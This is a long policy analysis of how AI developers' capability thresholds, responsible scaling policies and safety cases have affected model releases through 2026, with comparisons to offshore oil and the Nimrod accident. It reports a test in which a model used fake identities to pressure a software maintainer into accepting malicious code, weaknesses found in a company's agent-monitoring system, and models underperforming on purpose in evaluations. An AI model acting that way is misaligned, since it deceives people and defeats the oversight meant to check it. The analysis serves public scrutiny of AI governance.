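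OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open up new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

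*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published soon after the 2025 framework, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. Until it did, OpenAI's own rule was to halt further development of a model at that level.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and an alert threshold below each one. A model that reaches an alert threshold is examined more closely, and staff prepare a response before it can reach the critical level. If it reaches that level, a company committee must approve a written argument for its safety before general release.

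Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. This lowers the effective threshold, because the companies treat uncertainty as a reason to apply safeguards. It also partly offsets the problem of companies evaluating their own models, although each company still decides how much uncertainty justifies safeguards.

### Promises that depend on competitors

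OpenAI's framework lets it loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its 2025 post, OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

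Anthropic instead addresses the same problem by limiting when it promises to delay. It makes two promises, both about models over the AI-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

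Suppose instead that Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be careful. This is also when a company would feel the most pressure to release. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. If it went ahead mainly because its models added little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trust would have to approve the risk report.

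Anthropic justifies these conditions as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research or work for the public benefit. This argument is reasonable for any single company, but if every company makes it, each pointing to the least careful of the others, none will pause.

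### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept that commitment but made the thresholds more flexible. Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It dropped a specified sixfold safety buffer and extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought the level of this ability it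 had chosen as the trigger was dangerous enough to need them.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Anthropic reasoned that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from an employee stealing the weights. That may be right, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement just before it has to meet it.

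Version 3.0 ended the unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Not all later edits loosened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

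Virginia got stuck with an outdated cutoff. A company that can revise its thresholds won't have that problem, but it can also revise them when they become inconvenient, and outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of revision apart.

### What happened to the models

Companies rarely publish planned release dates, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model came out on time. The table therefore uses "no delay announced" as the closest available substitute for "on time."

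| Model | Threshold | Safeguards | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Lower weapons threshold not ruled out | ASL-3 classifiers and security | Released, no delay announced |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High for biology and chemistry | Trained refusals, monitoring, account bans | Released, no delay announced |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert threshold for weapons reached | Extra protections against misuse | Released to subscribers, no delay announced |
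| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | None for cyberattacks | Restricted access | Withheld from the public |
| Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical for cyberattacks, first not ruled out, then met | Stronger safeguards and monitoring | Some training paused before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | AI-research threshold judged not met | None triggered by that threshold | Released |
| Anthropic's next frontier models, November 2026 | AI-research threshold met by expectation | Better misuse classifiers in preparation | General release paused |

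In the three cases from 2025, the thresholds changed the conditions of release without visibly changing the date, so in the equation q rose while a stayed at zero. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon but could not rule it out, so it activated ASL-3 at launch, a decision it referred back to when it introduced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI said much the same about ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and operate a computer.

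The thresholds may still have caused delays. Both companies had prepared the safeguards before launch day, and they may have postponed the launch months earlier to allow for that work, without announcing it. A company could also have trained a less capable model to avoid the requirement. The public record doesn't show that either happened, but a launch on the announced day would look the same either way.

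Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026 after finding significant cybersecurity risks, according to the news site Parameter. The July version of Anthropic's policy has no cyberattack threshold, and its changelog doesn't mention removing one, so one of the most restrictive decisions in the table came from the company's general judgement rather than a capability threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the company's warnings were "marketing hype". Calling a model too dangerous to sell does attract attention, but Anthropic also gave up the revenue from selling it to the public.

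Astra is the best evidence that capability thresholds can slow companies down. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model. Within two weeks it was rewriting its framework and had paused certain frontier training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

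On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had met the threshold. Given suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The designation did not keep it off the market for long, and by November the research group Epoch AI was comparing it with its competitors.

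The threshold was only one reason for OpenAI's pause, which followed a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A security incident like this might have led OpenAI to stop and check its controls under any policy. The pause covered only some training, although the 2025 rule was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI's framework did not yet specify those safeguards, so the company had to write them while deciding what to do with the first model they applied to.

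By 18 November, OpenAI had described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after public release. A threshold that forces a company to build such controls may make releases safer even if it doesn't delay them.

### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI-research threshold. It made the declaration in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective investors. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

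Anthropic based the declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". One day earlier, it had judged in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has seen.

Acceleration had already been close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. In the policy's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations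 leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July to make clear that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed down. Four months later, it declared the threshold met under the revised definition. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the company changed the definition, as it approached the threshold, to avoid ever crossing it.

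Anthropic declared the threshold crossed despite its commercial interest in a lower risk rating. It may have been candid, but it also had legal reasons to be careful, since companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors in a share offering. By November, the declaration also had milder consequences for the company than it would have had under the original policy, because crossing the threshold no longer meant a pause if safeguards were inadequate. Outsiders can't judge how sound the declaration was, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

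On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restrictions. The biggest were a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model and a pause on the general release of new frontier models. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The table compares these restrictions with what the policy calls for once the AI-research threshold is met.

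| Step | Status under the policy |
|---|---|
| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems | Planned response to the threshold |
| Pursue ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments | Planned response to the threshold |
| Become better than outside bug hunters at finding ways past the filters | Planned response to the threshold |
| Publish risk reports on this work, with outside review | Planned response to the threshold |
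| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | Discretionary |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Discretionary |
| Limit employees' use of a frontier model | Discretionary |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Discretionary experiment |

The planned responses do not include a delay. The policy would have required one only under its two promises about competitors, and neither seems to have applied. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up. Anthropic also has not claimed that all its rivals can show catastrophic risk is contained. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral".

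Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. Anthropic chose to wait under its current policy. The original policy would have required it to wait if that policy had defined this standard as the necessary safeguard for the next level.

The pause on general release is less closely connected to the AI-research threshold. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Classifiers mainly stop customers from doing harm, such as planning a cyberattack, and do little about AI speeding up research inside the company. For the lower weapons threshold, the policy requires classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones. The company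 may well have met that minimum and decided it was too low.

Some reports confused the two delays. CyberScoop describes the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly describes a delay to training. The training delay affects a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain, and it could last beyond January. The release pause has no fixed end date and affects models that would otherwise have launched sooner, so customers will notice it first.

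### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of effect

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic would therefore wait two to three weeks for each day of postponement. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

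The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. While pretraining is delayed, staff can still improve algorithms and run smaller experiments, so the next model should start with better methods in January than it would have in November. Kentucky's bail law similarly reduced cash bail much more than it reduced detention.

The 14-day wait would have a greater effect than the single training delay if Anthropic kept it up, because a wait repeated for each new model slows the cycle in which AI helps to build better AI. The group estimates that the wait would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

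These figures come from a model of future AI progress, and Lifland describes the waiting-period estimates as highly uncertain. They also measure only how long capabilities are delayed. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve alignment and the security of its weights, and six weeks of work on those could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they otherwise would have.

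A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Those moves are a real sacrifice, which makes it less likely that the normal training schedule fully explains the delay. Investors seemed untroubled, since the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, but one morning's price is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

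### Brake or permission?

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that policies like Anthropic's were "pauses done right" because they set conditions for stopping and for starting again. Anthropic itself argues that thresholds force the company to do safety work before it can proceed, and that a team that needs people and computing for that work can point to a public commitment. Amodei adds that rivals copy responsible practices once one company has shown they are possible, and says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

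On the other reading, a threshold permits a company to continue as long as its models stay below it. Siméon Campos, a critic of the policies, wrote in 2023 that they understated the danger and let companies promise more than they delivered. Lifland, whose objection is more practical, expects that today's science will leave no way to avoid contested judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He would still give the government power to block releases, because he trusts the companies' own judgement even less.

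Virginia's sex offender risk assessment suggests how capability thresholds might make companies more willing to release models. Stevenson and Doleac think that judges gave shorter sentences for rape partly because a low score protected them from blame. A finding that a model is below the threshold could protect a company's executives in the same way, since they could point to the tests if the model later caused harm. The protection may be even stronger for a model above the threshold, where the company can point to safeguards it had promised in advance.

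Releases since 2025 fit parts of both readings. Thresholds led companies to add expensive safeguards that they might otherwise have added later or not at all. But companies usually still released models that crossed a threshold, and Anthropic's thresholds did not require its longest holds on releases. Hubinger's defence has become harder to apply to Anthropic since February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

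*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that companies adopt common thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate at each one before going further. Common thresholds would make it harder for a company to justify continuing on the grounds that its rivals won't stop. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it, and those choices would determine how many models it held back.

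### Release dates without thresholds

No one can observe when the companies would have released these models without thresholds. Researchers could estimate what would have happened to defendants without risk assessment tools in places such as Dane County and Travis County because courts handle thousands of similar cases. An AI company has only a handful of models, each more capable than the last, and it adopts new rules while its technology, customers and competitors are changing.

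Comparing models just above and just below a threshold wouldn't show how the threshold affects release timing either. In Kentucky, a fixed checklist determined whether defendants scored 13 or 14 points, just below or just above the threshold, and the people scoring them had little reason to prefer one score over the other. At an AI company, the people who classify a model know that putting it above the threshold could delay its release, so they may have a reason to put it below.

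Companies could show part of the effect by recording a planned release date before testing begins and publishing it afterwards. The gap between the planned and actual dates would show delays that arose late in the process. It would exclude time that managers had already set aside for safeguards and include delays from ordinary engineering problems, unless the company also recorded the reasons for delays so that these could be separated out. It also couldn't show whether a company would have delayed a release anyway out of general caution. Anthropic had no cyberattack threshold when it withheld Claude Mythos, so it might well have held back other models without thresholds too.

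## Safety cases as grounds for releasing an AI system

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer usually promises stronger safeguards. A safety case is the written argument that those safeguards are good enough to release the model. Engineers have long used safety cases to justify running nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft. Some led operators to find and fix hazards, while others mainly gave them a respectable reason to carry on as before.

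### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case covers only a stated use in a stated setting, so an argument for giving a model to a few vetted customers doesn't justify releasing it to the public. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). People who write a safety case are supposed to start it when design begins and keep it current until the system is retired.

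Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI models in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Several of them worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In their template, a claim is a statement about the world, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Nobody can test a claim as broad as "this model poses no unacceptable risk", so a safety case divides it into narrower claims, one for each kind of harm. It may also replace a hard-to-test claim with an easier one, such as replacing "the model can't help with real break-ins" with "the model does badly on practice break-ins". The first step adds the assumption that the list of harms is complete, and the second adds the assumption that practice break-ins resemble real ones.

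A defeater is a reason why a claim might not hold despite the evidence. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, separates evidence that a claim is false from doubts about whether the argument supports it. Suppose a company claims, based on practice break-ins, that amateurs can't use its model to break into a power station. If an amateur did so, the claim would be false. If the practice break-ins turned out to be nothing like real ones, the claim might still be true, but the company would no longer have a good reason to believe it.

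### An example: attacks on a power grid

Suppose a company wants to release a model to the public and claims the model cannot seriously help an amateur attack the computers that run a power grid. The company follows the template and defines serious help as raising a person with no security training to the level of a junior security professional. It tests the claim with 40 puzzles in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.

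In this invented example, amateurs with ordinary web search solve four puzzles on average and junior professionals solve 16. The company sets its limit at 12 to leave a margin. Amateurs using the model solve nine, so the model passes. But this result supports only one of the five claims the company needs.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has identified the easiest routes to serious harm | Published research and expert advice | An attack method that governments keep secret |
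| The puzzles resemble real attacks | Experiments and expert judgement | Staff chose puzzles that the model does badly on |
| Amateurs with the model score below the limit | Test results and independent checks | Marking errors or too few participants |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Records of the tools, prompts and extra training that staff tried | Better tools, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
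| The company would notice and stop new kinds of attack | Monitoring and an emergency plan | Harm that comes too fast, or reluctance to withdraw a product |

Suppose outside researchers then connect the released model to better tools and it solves 20 puzzles. The company reported its own result accurately, but the safety case fails because staff had not drawn out the model's full ability. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep improving tools, prompts and training until further effort brings little gain. They also recommend cautious limits, because attackers may have better data than the evaluators.

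The claims in the template are either true or false, but its developers suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. Adding probabilities can make a case look much weaker. If the company is 95 percent sure of each of five independent claims, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

Small tests add further doubt. If 30 amateurs try to complete an attack with the model's help and all 30 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A rate that high would be alarming for a model with millions of users.

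### When a model is able to help

In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is safe because it couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on this argument but later ones mostly would not. OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks, so it would struggle to argue that the model can't help with them.

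Inability arguments about biological weapons are also getting harder to make. Most early studies found that AI gave people little or no extra help with relevant tasks, but these studies were small and soon out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a newer study in which AI systems without safeguards gave substantially more help than internet access alone on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. A company that relied on the older studies would need to rewrite its safety case.

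Goemans and colleagues describe two alternatives, the control argument that safeguards prevent the harm and the trustworthiness argument that the model will consistently behave well even though it could do harm. Events in 2026 may undermine both arguments.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its misuse classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Any control argument that relied on those classifiers had an unknown flaw during that time. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, and OpenAI reported fixing those that affected its live systems. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Summaries of the last two incidents appear alongside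 Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

These findings all came from people looking for problems, in some cases after the company had put the system into use. None of them proves that releasing the models was a mistake.

### Piper Alpha

Safety cases spread after a series of industrial disasters. Hawkins lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people on an oil platform in the North Sea. After Piper Alpha, Britain required every offshore operator to submit a safety case and made it illegal to run an installation unless the regulator had accepted its safety case. Platforms already producing oil kept running while the regulator reviewed their cases.

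British oil output rose for most of the 1990s and peaked in 1999, so requiring a regulator to accept safety cases did not stop the industry from growing. Output might have grown faster without that requirement, but the effect is hard to measure because prices, taxes and technology also changed, and we can't observe how the same industry would have done without safety cases. The regime may also have helped the industry keep public support after the disaster, which would have made later projects easier to approve, but that effect is even harder to measure.

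### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

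*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the judge's report on the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The Nimrod stayed in service while BAE Systems and the ministry wrote its safety case, so the case did not delay the aircraft's use. Officials then had a large document declaring the aircraft safe, which probably made them less likely to look for the fault that caused the fire. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not prevent this. Haddon-Cave put some of the blame on QinetiQ and more on BAE Systems.

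Haddon-Cave still supported safety cases. He concluded that a properly prepared one would have saved the aircraft, and recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that authors would start by looking for danger. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which the military outsourced its safety cases, checked only whether staff had followed the process, and took too little advice from the people who operated the aircraft.

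### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees a more basic problem than poor workmanship. According to Hawkins's summary of her papers, she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. An engineer assigned to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and may overlook evidence that it isn't. The bias gets worse if the engineer starts writing the safety case after the system is finished, because by then a serious flaw is expensive to fix and the company is waiting to launch.

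She also worries that regulators who review safety cases adopt the outlook of the company that wrote the case instead of challenging it, according to an engineer's paraphrase on a mailing list for safety specialists. Ladkin (2014) replied in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asking why the engineers who certify civil aircraft didn't suffer from this bias if it was such a big problem. That question is weaker now, because after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation criticised the US regulator for delegating too much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing. But the Boeing example also supports Ladkin's broader point that biased assessment isn't limited to safety cases.

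Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend the method and reject some of the criticism. They argue, for example, that engineers don't always write safety cases at the end of development, and that people could ask whether any safety activity is worth the cost. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. According to research cited by Hobbs (2015) in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

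Hawkins's remedy is to make authors look, after each step, for evidence that their claim is false or that the argument doesn't support it, and then change the system or the argument. They must also separate their reasons for thinking a hazard is under control from general assurances about good procedures and competent staff, because these assurances can obscure the main argument. An independent reviewer then examines the result.

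This would probably have helped with the Nimrod, since the people who wrote its safety case barely looked for hazards. It offers less protection against an author with a financial reason to stop looking. An AI company's staff may sincerely search for defeaters, but their employer loses sales each week the search delays a launch.

### Who accepts an AI safety case

AI companies write their own safety cases, or similar documents with other names, such as Anthropic's risk reports, and also decide whether the arguments in them are good enough.

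METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025, and its reviews are the best public record of how outsiders judge these arguments. METR came closest to rejecting one in May 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey that was too small and badly worded, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

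METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because it had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. The lack of reports is a little like the Nimrod's record of continued flying, but it is stronger evidence. A hidden fault in an aircraft can go unnoticed for decades, whereas users would probably notice if a model could do all of their research. Still, the lack of reports could be observed only after the model's release, so it could not have justified the decision to release it.

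The review could not have delayed Opus 4.6, which was already on the market. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also covered models already in use. METR's criticism did affect the documents, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public versions of its February reports. None of METR's published reviews is known to have delayed a release, though outsiders can't tell whether private comments on drafts changed what Anthropic did with a model.

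### The August report and what readers could not see

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which it would meet its AI-research threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company wrote that the true figure was plausibly higher.

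The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, especially as Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader could not have known from it how close the company was to the threshold, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but had doubts about whether those models were still below the threshold. It did not publish the review until 5 November, just over 16 weeks later, which is a long time in an industry where new models come out every few months.

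METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although it got free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic could remove anything confidential from what METR published, and the report says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because that evidence could help competitors move faster.

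Publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying, but withholding them means readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. The argument may still be sound, but a safety case is much less useful to people outside the company when its evidence is secret.

Anthropic also controlled some of what METR could investigate. It dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic had the right to block a less extensive review published in October, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

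In September, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, arguing that METR had too few staff, was too close socially to people at AI companies, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR's November findings count against the suggestion that it was too close to Anthropic to criticise it. They don't address the point about authority, because METR can publish an unfavourable opinion but can't keep a model off the market.

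### Auditors, the White House accord and the European Union

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess, but it still chooses them and sets the terms of their access.

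Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

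In December the companies each agreed to hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor by the December deadline and release its next model before the auditor has reviewed anything. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Washington is considering making the accord legally binding, which could change this.

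The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under a voluntary code of practice published in 2025, companies can show that they comply by sending the EU's AI Office a report on each such model that includes their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. The report is close to a safety case, but companies don't need the office to accept it before they release the model.

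Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large company might be willing to risk the maximum fine, about 11 days of revenue, for an important launch, but losing access to the European market would cost it far more.

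| Who judges the case | Example | Can a poor case stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies | Only if the company's leaders decide to wait |
| An outside auditor who comments | METR at Anthropic; the White House accord | No, unless the company chooses to respond |
| A regulator that can act after release | The European Union | Not before launch, but the regulator can withdraw the model |
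| A regulator that must accept the case first | Britain's offshore industry | Yes |

### Which arrangement would slow release?

A developer that judges its own safety case has little reason to reject it. Writing the case takes staff time and sometimes reveals a problem, and fixing it can delay the release. But executives can also cite the finished case in their defense if the model later causes harm, much as a low risk score may have protected Virginia's judges from blame. Self-assessment therefore probably delays a few releases and makes the rest easier to justify. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general releases shows that a company can hold back its own models, but its leaders could end that pause whenever they considered their safeguards good enough.

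Adding an auditor who can comment on a release but not block it may well speed up releases, because a favourable opinion reassures customers, investors and politicians more than anything the company could write about itself, and an unfavourable one has no automatic consequence. The Nimrod aircraft, for example, kept flying although its managers had an independent adviser.

An unfavourable review can still put pressure on a company. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI-research threshold. METR may have hastened that decision, but Anthropic was already close to making it. Earlier in the week of METR's publication, the company had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). An auditor would have more influence if the company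 had to wait for the audit before launching and had to publish the full result.

A regulator that must accept a case before release would almost certainly slow releases, at least at first. Suppose it takes 60 days to review each case and rejects one in five, and a rejected company needs 90 days to fix the problem before another 60-day review. The average delay would be 60 + 0.2 × 150, or 90 days. Companies could shorten this by submitting drafts while they finish training. The number of rejections would understate the regulator's effect, because companies would hold back cases they expected to fail.

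Like a judge setting bail, the regulator would be blamed more for a mistaken release than for a needless delay, so it would tend to be cautious. This caution could weaken over time if the regulator depended on companies for its expertise and came to share their outlook, as Leveson fears. Official approval would then protect a company from blame better than any auditor's approval could.

The EU's powers probably have a smaller effect on launch dates, since a company can release a model first and defend it afterwards. The threat of withdrawal may make developers more careful or lead them to launch later in Europe than elsewhere. These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of either.

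Incentives are the main reason to expect auditors to speed releases and regulators to slow them. There is no public example of a regulator refusing an AI safety case before launch, and no comparison from the offshore industry isolates the effect of requiring a regulator to accept the safety case. The accord's audits could provide some evidence from 2027 onwards if companies publish each audit's end date and conclusion, along with the model's release date. If companies release models on schedule after unfavourable audits, the audits are not delaying releases.
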